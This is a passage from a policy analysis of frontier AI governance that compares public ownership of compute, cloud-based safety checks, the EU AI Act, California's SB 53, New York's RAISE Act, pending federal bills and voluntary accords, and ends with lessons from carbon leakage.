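- Excludability: the owner of a chip can refuse to let someone use it.
- Quantifiability: the owner can count chips and hours.
- Concentrated supply: Nvidia designs most of the leading chips, TSMC manufactures them in Taiwan, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced machines that TSMC needs.

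These properties let a government find out who is training large models, give capacity to projects it favours and refuse it to others. Sastry and colleagues also warn that better algorithms reduce the compute a developer needs, that some dangerous specialised models need little of it, and that control over compute can concentrate power. A more immediate limit for a public owner is that it can exclude a developer only from its own chips.

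### How a public cloud would apply a safety standard

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes four roles for compute providers: securing their customers' models, keeping records, verifying what customers do, and enforcing rules by limiting access. Airlines already do something similar when they check passengers' identities, keep records and refuse boarding.

A public cloud would start by identifying each customer and its owners, since a developer that had failed a safety test could rent through a shell company. Few customers want tens of thousands of chips at once, so the cloud could thoroughly check each one that does.

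The cloud would then look for large training runs. Suppose a customer rents 32,000 Nvidia H100 chips for three months, or about 7.8 million seconds, and each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. The total is

32,000 × 4 × 10^14 × 7.8 million ≈ 10^26 operations

At $2.50 per chip per hour, the rent comes to about $170 million. The cloud provider already records the number of chips and hours for billing. Heim and colleagues expect that basic technical data would also let it distinguish training from inference (using a finished model to answer requests).

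A cloud provider cannot tell whether a developer ran a particular safety test unless it has access to the developer's code and data. The contract would therefore have to require a report from outside testers, who could send it directly to the provider. Heim and colleagues hope that "confidential computing" will eventually let customers prove such details without revealing their secrets, but they say the technology needs more research.

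If the report is missing or bad, the cloud provider can refuse the developer more chips, stop the training run or stop running the finished model. Stopping a run delays one developer, while shutting down a popular model also cuts off its users, so a sensible contract would start with the mildest measure. None of these measures works if the developer has already copied the model to another cloud.

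The cloud would also report large runs and missing tests to a safety agency. If its public owner also controls an AI developer, the owner would have to keep these reports from that developer, because they would reveal how much compute its rivals use. Customers are more likely to welcome the cloud's security role than its reporting role, since better protection against theft benefits every developer that stores a model there.

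#### What the United States adopted and dropped

President Joe Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 would have put part of this scheme into practice. It directed the Commerce Department to make American cloud providers identify their foreign customers and report when those customers trained highly capable models. The department proposed rules in January 2024 but had not finished them when President Trump revoked the order a year later. The order had also required developers to share safety test results with the government. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) calls this requirement the only binding federal regulation aimed specifically at frontier AI.

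No federal law appears to require cloud providers to check safety tests or refuse untested models. Cloud companies can decline the request in the September 2026 advisory on distillation to share information about suspicious accounts. A public cloud could write all of these duties into its contracts without new legislation from Congress.

### Who owns frontier-scale compute

At the end of 2025, the world's working AI chips had the computing power of about 16 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Epoch AI estimates from chip sales that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute, up from 63% in early 2024.

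The developers that use the most compute do not always own it. The table combines Epoch AI's estimates of use, from *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), with its information on suppliers, from *AI Chip Owners*.

| Developer | Compute used, December 2025 (millions of H100-equivalents) | Main owners of the chips |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | Google |
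| Anthropic | 1.19 | Amazon, Google |
| Meta | 1.00 | Meta |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 | SpaceX |

These five developers used about 6.1 million H100-equivalents, or 38% of the working total. The estimates are rough, and Google DeepMind's true figure could be from 1.0 to 2.5 million. Much of the remaining compute runs advertising systems, smaller developers' models and open-weight models.

Developers also rent from their rivals. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX up to $15 billion a year to rent its Colossus 1 data centre, which has about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2. Epoch AI reports that the hourly price of renting an AI chip had risen by about 30% that year by May, probably because OpenAI and Anthropic were buying so much capacity.

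### What governments own and what they ask for

Governments own a small and shrinking share of AI computing capacity. Private companies' share of capacity in known AI clusters rose from 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *GPU Clusters*. Public capacity was growing 1.8-fold a year and private capacity 2.7-fold. At those rates, a public share of 20% would fall to 14% in a year.

Even that share overstates what a public owner could offer developers, because much public capacity is reserved for other work. El Capitan, the largest known public machine in May 2025, mainly simulates nuclear weapons. It has roughly 44,000 chips, each about as fast as an H100, or 0.3% of the world total. Britain's Isambard-AI, which *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) lists among the country's scientific and AI machines, has about 5,400 chips.

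The European Union has larger plans, and in July 2026 it invited bids for up to seven AI "gigafactories" with at least 100,000 advanced chips each. Governments would provide about €10 billion and private investors €20 billion, though only about €1 billion was committed at the time (Stan, 2026, *Europe opens bidding for seven AI 'gigafactories'*). The EU wants the sites to operate by mid-2028 (Euronews, 2026, *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train AI technologies*).

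The gigafactories may still be a small part of worldwide capacity by then. If all seven open on time and each of their 700,000 chips is as powerful as five H100s, together they would provide 3.5 million H100-equivalents. Worldwide capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. At that pace, it would grow from 16 million H100-equivalents in late 2025 to about 174 million by mid-2028, and the gigafactories would have 2% of it.

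Governments would not fully control that 2% either. Under the *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) from EuroHPC JU, the EU's supercomputing body, consortia will build and run the sites while public bodies buy computing time on them. A government that buys a third of the time can set conditions for that third, but it would have to negotiate conditions for the rest in the tender.

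Governments play a larger role in the Gulf. The United Arab Emirates and Japan account for nearly two-thirds of the government-backed AI investment that CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI* tracks outside the usual private spending, though the think tank's totals combine announced plans with money already spent. Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund backs the AI company HUMAIN, according to *Punctuated Equilibria in Artificial Intelligence* (2026). A government department in Abu Dhabi sponsors a $3.54 billion cloud with more than 4,000 advanced Nvidia chips, but the American company Oracle operates it.

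| Public project | Published terms or purpose |
|---|---|
| France's Adastra2 | Academic and industry researchers apply through a national allocation system |
| Abu Dhabi's Sovereign AI Cloud | Sensitive government data must stay in the emirate |
| EU's Frontier AI Grand Challenge | The winner must train a very large model and make it openly available |
| University of Cape Town's African Compute Initiative | Universities share access, under detailed rules still to come |

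The prominent conditions on access to public compute concern who may use a machine, where data stays and who benefits from the results, rather than models' dangerous abilities. Europe's Grand Challenge offers one project up to 2.5% of the EU's public supercomputing capacity for a year, according to EuroHPC JU (2026). Granted AI's *1,000+ Opportunities* lists a minimum model size equivalent to 400 billion parameters. The project must also publish its model, which serves researchers and small companies well but could conflict with a safety standard, because nobody can recall published weights. A public cloud provider could resolve the conflict by testing the finished model before release and waiving the requirement if the results were alarming.

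### A public owner with a tenth of the capacity

Suppose customers can rent ten million chips worldwide and a public owner has one million of them. A developer rents 500,000 of the public chips at $20,000 each a year, for a total of $10 billion a year. The owner introduces a safety standard that would cost the developer $1 billion a year, including the cost of later releases. Moving to another cloud would cost $200 million, mostly for adapting software.

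When chips are scarce, the developer has to outbid other customers for capacity elsewhere. If it pays 30% more, its annual rent rises to $13 billion. Leaving then costs $3.2 billion in the first year and complying costs $1 billion, so the developer complies.

When chips are plentiful, other clouds have 500,000 idle chips at the old price. Moving costs only $200 million, so the developer leaves. The public owner could keep it for a year with a discount of slightly more than $800 million, about 8% of the rent, but the public would then be paying for most of the safety standard.

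The market in 2026 looks more like the scarcity case, but scarcity gives the owner less lasting power than the example suggests. If the developer outbids a group of drug companies for private chips, those companies need replacements, and the public cloud now has 500,000 unused chips. The drug companies have no frontier models to test, so they meet the standard without changing anything. After the swap, total demand and supply are the same as before, and the 30% premium disappears. The owner's data centre is full of customers that meet its standard, and the developer works as it did before.

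The owner could prevent the swap by leaving the chips idle, but it would lose $10 billion a year in rent. Otherwise its power lasts only as long as contracts and software keep customers from moving. If everyone could move freely, the five large developers, which use 38% of all capacity, would fit into the 90% that the public does not own. They would not fit only if the public owned more than 62%.

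Owning a data centre that a developer relies on can matter more than owning a large share of the world's compute. Amazon's campus in Indiana held chips equivalent to about 500,000 H100s at the end of 2025, and Anthropic used much of the campus's capacity. The campus had about 3% of the world's compute but could have provided as much as 42% of Anthropic's. It uses Amazon's own Trainium chips, so if Anthropic had lost access, it would have had to adapt its software as well as find new machines. A public owner of the campus could have had more influence over Anthropic than the owner of a cloud three times the size that Anthropic did not use, but that influence would not have extended to other developers.

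### Ways around a public cloud

#### Private data centres and foreign clouds

Google, Meta and SpaceX already own large data centres, so a public cloud has little influence over them. OpenAI and Anthropic could do the same. Both have reportedly considered investing in their own compute, and Anthropic planned to buy a large number of Google's chips in 2026, according to Epoch AI. New sites take time to build, so a public cloud has the most influence over a developer that is growing quickly and has no spare machines.

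A developer could also rent compute abroad. Heim and colleagues say their scheme depends on many countries adopting it, since developers could otherwise move to places with weaker oversight. Epoch AI estimated that in May 2025 the United States had about three-quarters of the performance of known AI clusters and China had 15%. If a quarter of the 16 million H100-equivalents were outside the United States, 4 million would be abroad, more than twice what OpenAI used.

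However, most of those foreign chips already have users, and many depend on American suppliers. Nvidia provides chips for 45% of the infrastructure projects that CNAS tracks. The US government can therefore attach conditions to chip exports, alone or with other countries that control the supply, but a public cloud company cannot.

#### Training across several sites

A developer can divide a training run among several cloud providers so that none of them sees all of it. Google trained Gemini 1.0 across more than one data centre, and Epoch AI's *AI Supercomputers* suggests that power shortages may lead other developers to do the same. If five providers each handle a fifth of a run of 10^26 operations, each records only 2 × 10^25, too few to trigger a check at 10^26.

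Providers could add up their records, or a public cloud could require customers to declare where else they train. Training across several sites also requires exchanging a lot of data, which slows the run and leaves traces. But a dishonest customer could claim that the traffic came from other work, and Heim and colleagues regard making detection robust to evasion as an unsolved problem.

#### Cheaper training

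Better algorithms may become the most important way for developers to avoid a public cloud. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) disclosed on 4 December that Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, with under 10^26 operations. At the speed assumed above, Anthropic's whole fleet of late 2025 could perform 10^26 operations in about two and a half days.

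The world's 16 million H100-equivalents could carry out about 500 three-month runs at once, each using 32,000 H100s. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects estimates that the compute needed for a given ability falls about three- or fourfold a year. If it falls threefold, a run with the same result would need about 10,700 H100s next year and 3,600 the year after. Hardware capacity is also growing 2.6-fold a year, so the number of possible simultaneous runs would rise from 500 to 3,900 in one year and to about 30,000 in two.

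backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argued that the disclosure was bad news for agreements that rely on monitoring compute, since smaller, unmonitored clusters might soon be enough to train dangerous models. Another user replied that Anthropic had said "most" models, so its strongest ones may have used more. Other developers may also need more compute than Anthropic. The company believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), although it cannot see their figures.

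A leading developer also needs far more compute than its final training runs use. In 2024, OpenAI used most of its research compute for experiments rather than final runs, and in 2025 it divided its total compute about equally between research and serving users. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You) reports that Anthropic's bill for computing power and related infrastructure was almost $10 billion from July to September 2026. The $170 million run in the earlier example would cost less than 2% of that.

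Cloud providers therefore have much more power over a developer's business than over any single model. A company that serves hundreds of millions of people cannot hide its need for compute or quickly replace a large supplier, but a small group that wants to build one dangerous model and has no customers to serve may be able to do both.

A public cloud should count a customer's total compute use over a year, not just its largest training run. The total should include reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that teaches a model skills such as writing code, because a model can improve greatly at that stage without a larger initial run. The cloud should also require tests of what the finished model can do, however little compute was used to train it.

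### A government monopoly on frontier compute

Some proposals go much further than a public cloud. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China called for a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people in every cognitive field. Hastings-Woodhouse examines a scenario in which the US government runs the country's only AGI project.

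The Defense Production Act might let the president create such a monopoly without nationalising any developer. The act allows the government to make companies accept defence contracts and to control the distribution of essential materials, services and facilities. If the government reserved all large clusters for its own project, private developers would keep their shareholders and staff but could no longer train frontier models. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that lawyers dispute whether this is feasible, especially without approval from Congress or the courts, and takes no position on whether it would be a good idea.

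A government monopoly would close the domestic coverage gap more completely than any ownership stake or cloud contract, but it would be hard to enforce because training is cheap. The government would have to control or inspect every American cluster capable of a training run of 10^26 operations, including clusters used for advertising systems or drug discovery. If a quarter of the world's compute remained abroad, it could support about 125 runs of that size at once.

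The project would also concentrate power. The officials who judged whether a model was safe would work for the government that wanted to use it, and they would have no private competitor's model to compare it with. Konisky and Teodoro found that American regulators penalise public polluters less often than private ones, which suggests that such a government might also be lenient with its own project. One theft or one bad decision could affect the country's entire frontier effort. Foreign governments might also see the project as a bid for military dominance and speed up their own work.

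Hastings-Woodhouse proposes safeguards including a board of technical experts with legal authority to stop training of new models, pauses at fixed risk thresholds, internal auditors, and a protected channel for staff who disagree. Sastry and colleagues discuss another, multiparty control, in which a risky training run can start only if several separate parties approve it. These safeguards would help only if the president could not dismiss everyone whose approval the project needed.

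*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a less extreme arrangement, in which the United States and its allies share the cost of a large cluster with private companies. No single government would control the cluster, and the partners could agree on one safety standard for everyone who used it. But the standard would reach only developers that chose to use the cluster. The paper compares the cluster's cost to the $20 billion to $50 billion cost of the largest corporate projects, while Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) projects that the biggest cloud and technology companies will invest $770 billion in 2026. Developers that disliked the partnership's standard could avoid it by using one of the many other clusters, unless the law applied the same standard there.

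## What regulation covers and what it misses

A law could apply one safety standard in every data centre, whoever owned the computers or the developer renting them, which is the usual argument for regulation over public ownership. But the main AI laws of 2026 bind only developers above a certain size, and the American ones mostly require those companies to write, publish and follow a safety plan.

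### Three laws on frontier models

The EU's AI Act applies to any company that puts a general-purpose model on the European market, wherever the company is based. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act apply to developers of much larger models and impose most duties only on companies with large revenues. Most of the thresholds and duties below come from *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine sets of rules by the think tank CSIS.

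| Law | Threshold | Main duties | Maximum fine | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^23 training operations for basic duties, 10^25 for the strictest | Evaluate models, reduce serious risks, report incidents, protect against theft | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties since August 2025, fines possible from August 2026 |
| SB 53 | 10^26 operations, plus $500 million in yearly revenue for full duties | Publish and follow a safety framework, report on new models and incidents | $1 million per violation | In force since January 2026 |
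| RAISE Act | The same as SB 53 | Similar to SB 53, with incident reports within 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Signed in December 2025, starts in January 2027 |

SB 53 largely lets developers decide what their safety frameworks contain. A company must test for as long as it promises to, whether that is a month or a day. According to *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), California chose this approach because AI changes so fast that detailed rules might be wrong within a year. The state therefore trusts companies to design their own precautions, but makes them disclose the evidence and lets officials check it. The disclosures should then help legislators write better laws.

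Neither state's law lets officials hold back a release. A stricter California bill, SB 1047, would have required developers to be able to shut their models down completely, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. CSIS found no such requirement in the newer state bills it studied.

The American laws also cover fewer kinds of harm. SB 53 and RAISE concentrate on catastrophes that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. If a model helped criminals carry out a cyberattack that killed 30 people and did $800 million of damage, the attack would fall below both limits. In the EU, a single death can count as a serious incident, and so can a violation of fundamental rights.

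#### Who signed the EU code of practice

The AI Act states its strictest duties in broad terms, and a voluntary code of practice explains how a company can meet them. The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. It generally requires outside evaluation of the most powerful models, though a company can skip this if it cannot find qualified evaluators or if the model is similar to one already judged safe.

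OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral AI were among the companies that had signed the whole code when the European Commission published its list of signatories in August 2025. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code went beyond the Act, and no leading Chinese developer was on the list.

A company that refuses to sign the code still has to obey the Act, but it must show its compliance another way. The code therefore affects coverage less than a reader might assume from the list of signatories. The main practical difference is that the Commission can check a signatory against detailed promises, but it must first agree with Meta, which has not signed, on what counts as adequate evidence.

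### Which developers each instrument reaches

Four hypothetical developers show how the laws compare with an American public stake. The domestic leader has trained a model with 2 × 10^26 operations and earns $10 billion a year. The small laboratory has used 5 × 10^25 operations and earns $40 million. The foreign laboratory is Chinese, has used 2 × 10^26 operations and earns $1 billion, partly from American and European customers. The open-weight publisher is an American start-up that has used 3 × 10^25 operations and earns almost nothing.

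| Developer | American public stake | EU AI Act | SB 53 | RAISE Act, from January 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domestic leader | All its conduct, if the owner has control | Strictest duties for models it offers in the EU | Full duties | Full duties |
| Small domestic laboratory | All its conduct, if the owner buys control | Strictest duties for models it offers in the EU | None | None |
| Foreign laboratory | No realistic way to gain control | Strictest duties for models it offers in the EU | Full duties on paper, hard to enforce | Full duties on paper, hard to enforce |
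| Open-weight publisher | Future releases, but not published copies | Strictest duties, because the open-source exemption ends at 10^25 | None | None |

Law has its clearest advantage over public ownership when the developer is foreign. An American owner can't buy control of a Chinese developer, but a government can make safety tests a condition of selling in its market. Domestic and foreign sellers then face the same cost, so customers in that market have less reason to switch between them. In the earlier sales model, a rule that bound all the sellers produced no leakage.

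An owner's control is broader than a regulator's in two other ways. First, its standard applies to the firm's work abroad and even to models the firm never offers at home. Second, an owner can act on matters that no statute covers. It could move a tenth of the firm's computing power to safety research, refuse to let a model run experiments unsupervised, or replace a chief executive who ignores warnings. A regulator would first have to find legal authority for any of these actions.

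None of the three laws imposes duties on the companies that rent out the computers. SB 1047 would have required operators of computing clusters to check their customers, but CSIS found that the laws that followed it in California and New York apply only to developers.

### How regulation leaks

#### Models below the threshold

The choice of threshold greatly affects how many models a law covers. According to CSIS, Epoch AI's records in May 2026 included three models above 10^26 operations and about 15 between 10^25 and 10^26. The European threshold of 10^25 therefore covered about 18 of these models, while the Californian threshold of 10^26 covered three.

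Kaplan disclosed in December that Anthropic had trained most of its 2026 models with under 10^26 operations, so this problem affects even the top of the field. Anthropic would still need a safety framework under SB 53 if any of its models had passed that threshold, because the duty falls on the company. But the law requires a public report only for a new model that is itself above the threshold. One of the world's most capable models could fall below it, and Anthropic's report on that model would be voluntary.

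Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) had predicted this kind of failure in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*. Soon after Newsom vetoed SB 1047, OpenAI released o1, which gave better answers by spending longer on each question, and a smaller version, o1-mini. o1-mini beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding, but it almost certainly used too little training compute for SB 1047 to have covered it.

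Developers can also argue about which operations count. Suppose a company uses 9 × 10^25 operations to train a model and another 2 × 10^25 to generate its training text. The model is covered if the regulator counts both, for a total of 1.1 × 10^26, but exempt if the regulator leaves out the generated text. Ball and Ramakrishnan list similar questions about failed training runs and models that keep learning after release, and warn that companies may exploit the answers to stay just below the threshold.

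One proposal is to regulate companies instead of models, for example by covering any developer that spends more than a set amount on AI research each year. This would cover Anthropic however efficiently it trained its models, but it would miss a small group that cheaply copied a dangerous ability a year or two later. The EU's approach is a useful addition because the European AI Office can place a model under the strictest rules even if it was trained with fewer than 10^25 operations. An early version of SB 53 would have let California's attorney general propose something similar to the legislature, but the final law left this out.

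#### Leaving a market

A developer can avoid a jurisdiction's law on sales by not selling there. In 2024 Meta withheld its new multimodal Llama models, which handle images as well as text, from the EU and blamed an unpredictable regulatory environment. The main dispute was over personal data rather than AI safety, but a developer could respond to a safety rule the same way.

Whether a developer would comply with a European rule or leave the market depends on the cost of the rule. A developer that makes $2 billion a year in profit from European customers would pay $100 million for tests and paperwork to keep them. If Europe required it to delay each release by six months everywhere, at a cost of $3 billion, it would do better to leave. If the delay applied only in Europe, the developer could launch there last, and the model would be just as dangerous in the rest of the world while European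 users waited.

*AI regulation* (Lancieri, 2025) argues that governments competing over AI must choose between two risks. If their rules differ, companies can play one country off against another. If each country closes its market to prevent this, the rules fragment and companies face conflicting demands. Groups of countries with similar interests may agree on common rules, though Lancieri expects the high stakes to make this difficult.

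#### Small fines and late laws

SB 53's penalty is too small to deter a leading developer by itself. TensorFeed reports that it is $1 million per violation, enforceable by the state attorney general. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic took in $1 million about every eight minutes. The EU's maximum fine of 3% of revenue is much more serious, since it would be $1.8 billion for a developer with $60 billion in revenue. Bad publicity and lawsuits may worry an American developer more than the state's fine.

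A fine also requires someone to discover the violation. Legislators removed mandatory outside audits from drafts of both SB 53 and RAISE, while Illinois kept them in SB 315. Singer and colleagues argue that California still needs to build its capacity to evaluate models and make sure companies report enough about serious incidents. A year after passing SB 53, the state still had to decide, among other things, how detailed a company's framework must be and how officials should sort the incident reports they receive.

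Even a well-designed law may arrive late, whereas a controlling owner could adopt a testing rule at one board meeting. New York's legislature passed RAISE in June 2025, but it takes effect in January 2027, about eighteen months later. A Chinese developer six months behind the American frontier, the gap CAISI measured, could reach the frontier of June 2025 and then make another year's progress before the law applied to anyone. In Congress, eleven AI bills left committee over the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

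Companies use the time before a law passes to shape its content. CSIS found that strict state bills failed while modest ones that resembled existing industry practice became law. In October 2026 *Politico* published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged it much weaker than a bill already before the House and argued that it could make dangerous releases harder to stop. Amodei publicly called for stronger legislation the following month, so the draft may not show everything the company would accept. It still shows why a public owner shouldn't let companies write the laws that will regulate them.

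### Three bills in Congress

In early December 2026, Congress was discussing three proposals to regulate frontier AI. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones, according to Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*. None would override stronger state laws.

The FRONTIER Act has the most detailed coverage rules. An earlier federal draft, from June, had set a revenue threshold for frontier developers, according to FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, which would have let a well-funded laboratory with no sales escape. The version of FRONTIER introduced in July removed that threshold from the lowest tier. Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) sets out three tiers:

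| Tier | Who belongs to it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who has trained, or started training, a model above 10^26 operations | Report on new models when deploying them, and report serious incidents |
| Large | Also has over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending | Publish and follow a safety framework, with a yearly outside audit |
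| Very large | Also has over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending | Hire a licensed outside organisation for continuous assessment |

The company's revenue and spending are measured over 36 months. A laboratory that had raised $5 billion and sold nothing would not owe stock under the Sanders bill, but under FRONTIER it would have to report incidents as soon as it started training a large enough model. It would not need a framework or audit until it had some revenue.

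The July version would also let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model's development, release or internal use if it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, renewable only after a new finding. Breaking an order would carry a fine of up to $10 million per violation per day, and a wilful violation would be a crime. A company earning an extra $20 million a day from a banned model could afford the fine, so the criminal penalty would be the stronger deterrent.

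The new regulator could raise the compute threshold by rule, but the summary gives it no power to lower it. This looks badly suited to the way AI has developed, because better algorithms have made lowering the threshold more urgent. The July version would also have stopped states from adding their own rules on transparency, audits and incident reports. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows that the House sent that version to committee on 23 July with sponsors from both parties. Trahan has since revised it to remove the override of state laws, and her Republican partner, Jay Obernolte, has not formally joined the new version.

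Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. It would require developers to get a licence before releasing an advanced model. The requirement would cover every company that wants to sell such a model in the United States, including foreign companies, but it would do less about a dangerous model that a company keeps for its own research.

The discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act would cover that case by placing government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal use as well as before release. Hashim and colleagues regard it as the strongest of the three. Models would have to meet government standards, and developers would be liable for unintended harm their models did to outsiders. CAISI could also limit how fast a company's models improve and require human oversight of AI research, which would in effect let it ban fully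 automated research. No existing law gives an American regulator such detailed control over training, and without the Act a public owner could get it only by controlling the board.

The draft has one Republican backer, Celeste Maloy, who released an outline in November with the Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer. In her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Jacobs calls it "a floor – not a ceiling" for state laws. Apart from emergency orders, most of its measures would start 18 months after it became law. The current Congress ends in January 2027, so the sponsors will almost certainly have to start again in the next one. If the bill became law in June 2027, most of the rules would apply from December 2028.

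### Voluntary accords

Governments can also ask companies for promises, which takes much less time than passing a law. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of checks that they accepted:

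- controls on each model's abilities and behaviour during training and use
- an internal team that checks whether the controls work
- an outside auditor or evaluator that does the same
- an independent committee of the board that receives all their reports and makes sure the company fixes problems

The accord covers most of the leading American developers, including Meta, which had refused to sign the EU code. Meta may have joined because its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote the accord. Stan (2026), in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*, relays reports that he proposed the idea and circulated the draft. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon attended the lunch where the others agreed to it, but neither company signed. Both companies develop models and rent computing power to other developers, so the accord leaves a gap among suppliers as well as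 developers.

The accord has no penalties and no timetable. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. The administration's Super Intelligence Force has since given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. A company that missed the deadline would not violate any statute, though it might fear the kind of informal pressure that delayed GPT-5.6.

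#### What became of the 2023 commitments

Sixteen companies made such promises to the White House in 2023 and 2024, accepting eight commitments on topics such as outside testing, protecting model weights and reporting their models' limits. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) broke the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and searched each company's public documents up to the end of 2024 for evidence that it had met them.

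The average score was 52%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple, which had joined only in July 2024, scored lowest, at 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of leading developers, had the six highest scores, all at least 60%. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and eleven of the sixteen scored zero.

These scores measure what companies disclosed, which may be less than what they did. A company has good reasons not to describe its defences against thieves, and some of the sixteen mostly do not develop models. The scores also can't show how much the companies would have done without the promise. The government had created no way to check, so two years later outsiders could not tell whether most of these companies were protecting their model weights. The 2026 accord's outside auditors could fix this if their findings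 reach the public or a regulator, but the accord has them report to the company's board.

Voluntary promises also don't cover companies that decline to make them. Schiff wrote in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026) that legislation was needed to require independent monitors at every company. The signatories of a September letter to Senate leaders, published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), welcomed the companies' recent openness but wanted the government to set binding standards and require independent audits.

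### Using ownership to develop a standard and law to extend it

A public owner could try a safety measure, such as four weeks of outside testing, at its own firm before a legislature required it of every developer. After three releases, legislators could compare the firm's published results with the forecasts of companies that oppose the rule.

This is plausible because SB 53 and RAISE both grew out of practices that leading developers had already adopted. But those practices came from private firms, and Illinois made audits compulsory without owning any developer. A public owner adds the ability to try practices more expensive than a private firm would volunteer for, and to publish the results even when they embarrass the firm it owns.

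The owner would also have a financial reason to want the law, since its firm earns more when rivals have to meet the same standard. That makes a public owner a useful ally for legislators who want wide coverage. The same motive could tempt the government to write rules that only its own firm can easily meet, for example by requiring a screening program the firm has patented. A law can reduce this danger by setting a required result, such as a limit on how often testers can get weapons instructions from a model, and letting each company choose its method.

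The agency that enforces the law should not also hold the government's shares in AI developers. Konisky and Teodoro's study of American polluters suggests that regulators go easier on public facilities even when a different level of government owns them, so separating the two roles may not be enough. Requiring outside audits of every developer and publishing the results would make lenient treatment easier to see.

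Trying a measure at the publicly owned firm before legislating leaves its rivals uncovered in the meantime. If a trial over three releases takes a year and the law takes another eighteen months to pass and come into force, that gap lasts two and a half years. Congress could shorten the most dangerous part of the wait by passing emergency powers first, as the SAFE AI Act's sponsors propose, and adding detailed testing rules once the owned firm has tried them. Even the finished law would have little power over a foreign laboratory that trained its models abroad and sold nothing in the United States.

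## Carbon leakage and border charges as a model for AI

A carbon price in Europe does not apply to a steelworks in India, but the European Union can charge for the carbon emitted in making steel when that steel is imported. This is called a border adjustment, a charge or requirement on imports that matches what domestic producers face. A border adjustment for AI might extend a safety standard to foreign developers that sell in the same market. Climate economists have spent two decades estimating how much activity moves abroad when a rule binds only some producers, but comparable research on AI has barely begun.

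### How carbon policy leaks

Pirlot (2024), in *Carbon Leakage and International Climate Change Law*, describes competition as one of two main channels of carbon leakage. A carbon price raises a European steelmaker's costs, so foreign steelmakers win some of its customers, and the company may build its next plant abroad. In AI, customers may switch to a rival's model and developers may build data centres overseas. Overseas building is harder to reverse, because a data centre stays in place for years, while lost customers can return within weeks.

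The other channel is the price of fuel. If Europe burns less coal, the world price falls and other countries burn more. The AI counterpart is the computing power that a restrained developer frees for its rivals. Most economic models show more carbon leaking through fuel prices than through trade in goods, but governments aim their countermeasures at trade. Pirlot points out that fuel prices are hard to control, and that they recover as foreign demand rises, which limits the damage. Cheap coal abroad also doesn't directly hurt companies at home. A publicly owned AI developer would have more reason to lobby for a charge on foreign models than to worry about who rented the chips it no longer used.

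Leakage can begin before a rule takes effect. Oil producers that expect strict climate policy may pump more now, according to Resources for the Future's *Leakage in Climate Policy Discourse*. A developer that expects a licensing law in eighteen months has a similar reason to publish its model's weights this year.

Technology can produce a positive spillover instead. German subsidies for solar power in the 2000s created a large market for panels, Chinese manufacturers learned to make them cheaply, and countries without a carbon price now install them to save money. Gerlagh and Kuik, in *Spill or Leak?* (2014), added such spillovers to a trade model and found that even moderate ones could make the leakage rate negative, meaning that emissions outside the regulated countries also fell. In AI, a cheap and reliable filter for weapons requests could spread this way, but a month's delay before release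 could not, because the cost of adopting it would not fall over time.

### Forecasts and later measurements

Branger and Quirion's meta-analysis, *Would Border Carbon Adjustments prevent carbon leakage and heavy industry competitiveness losses?* (2013; published in a journal in 2014), combined 310 estimates from 25 modelling studies.

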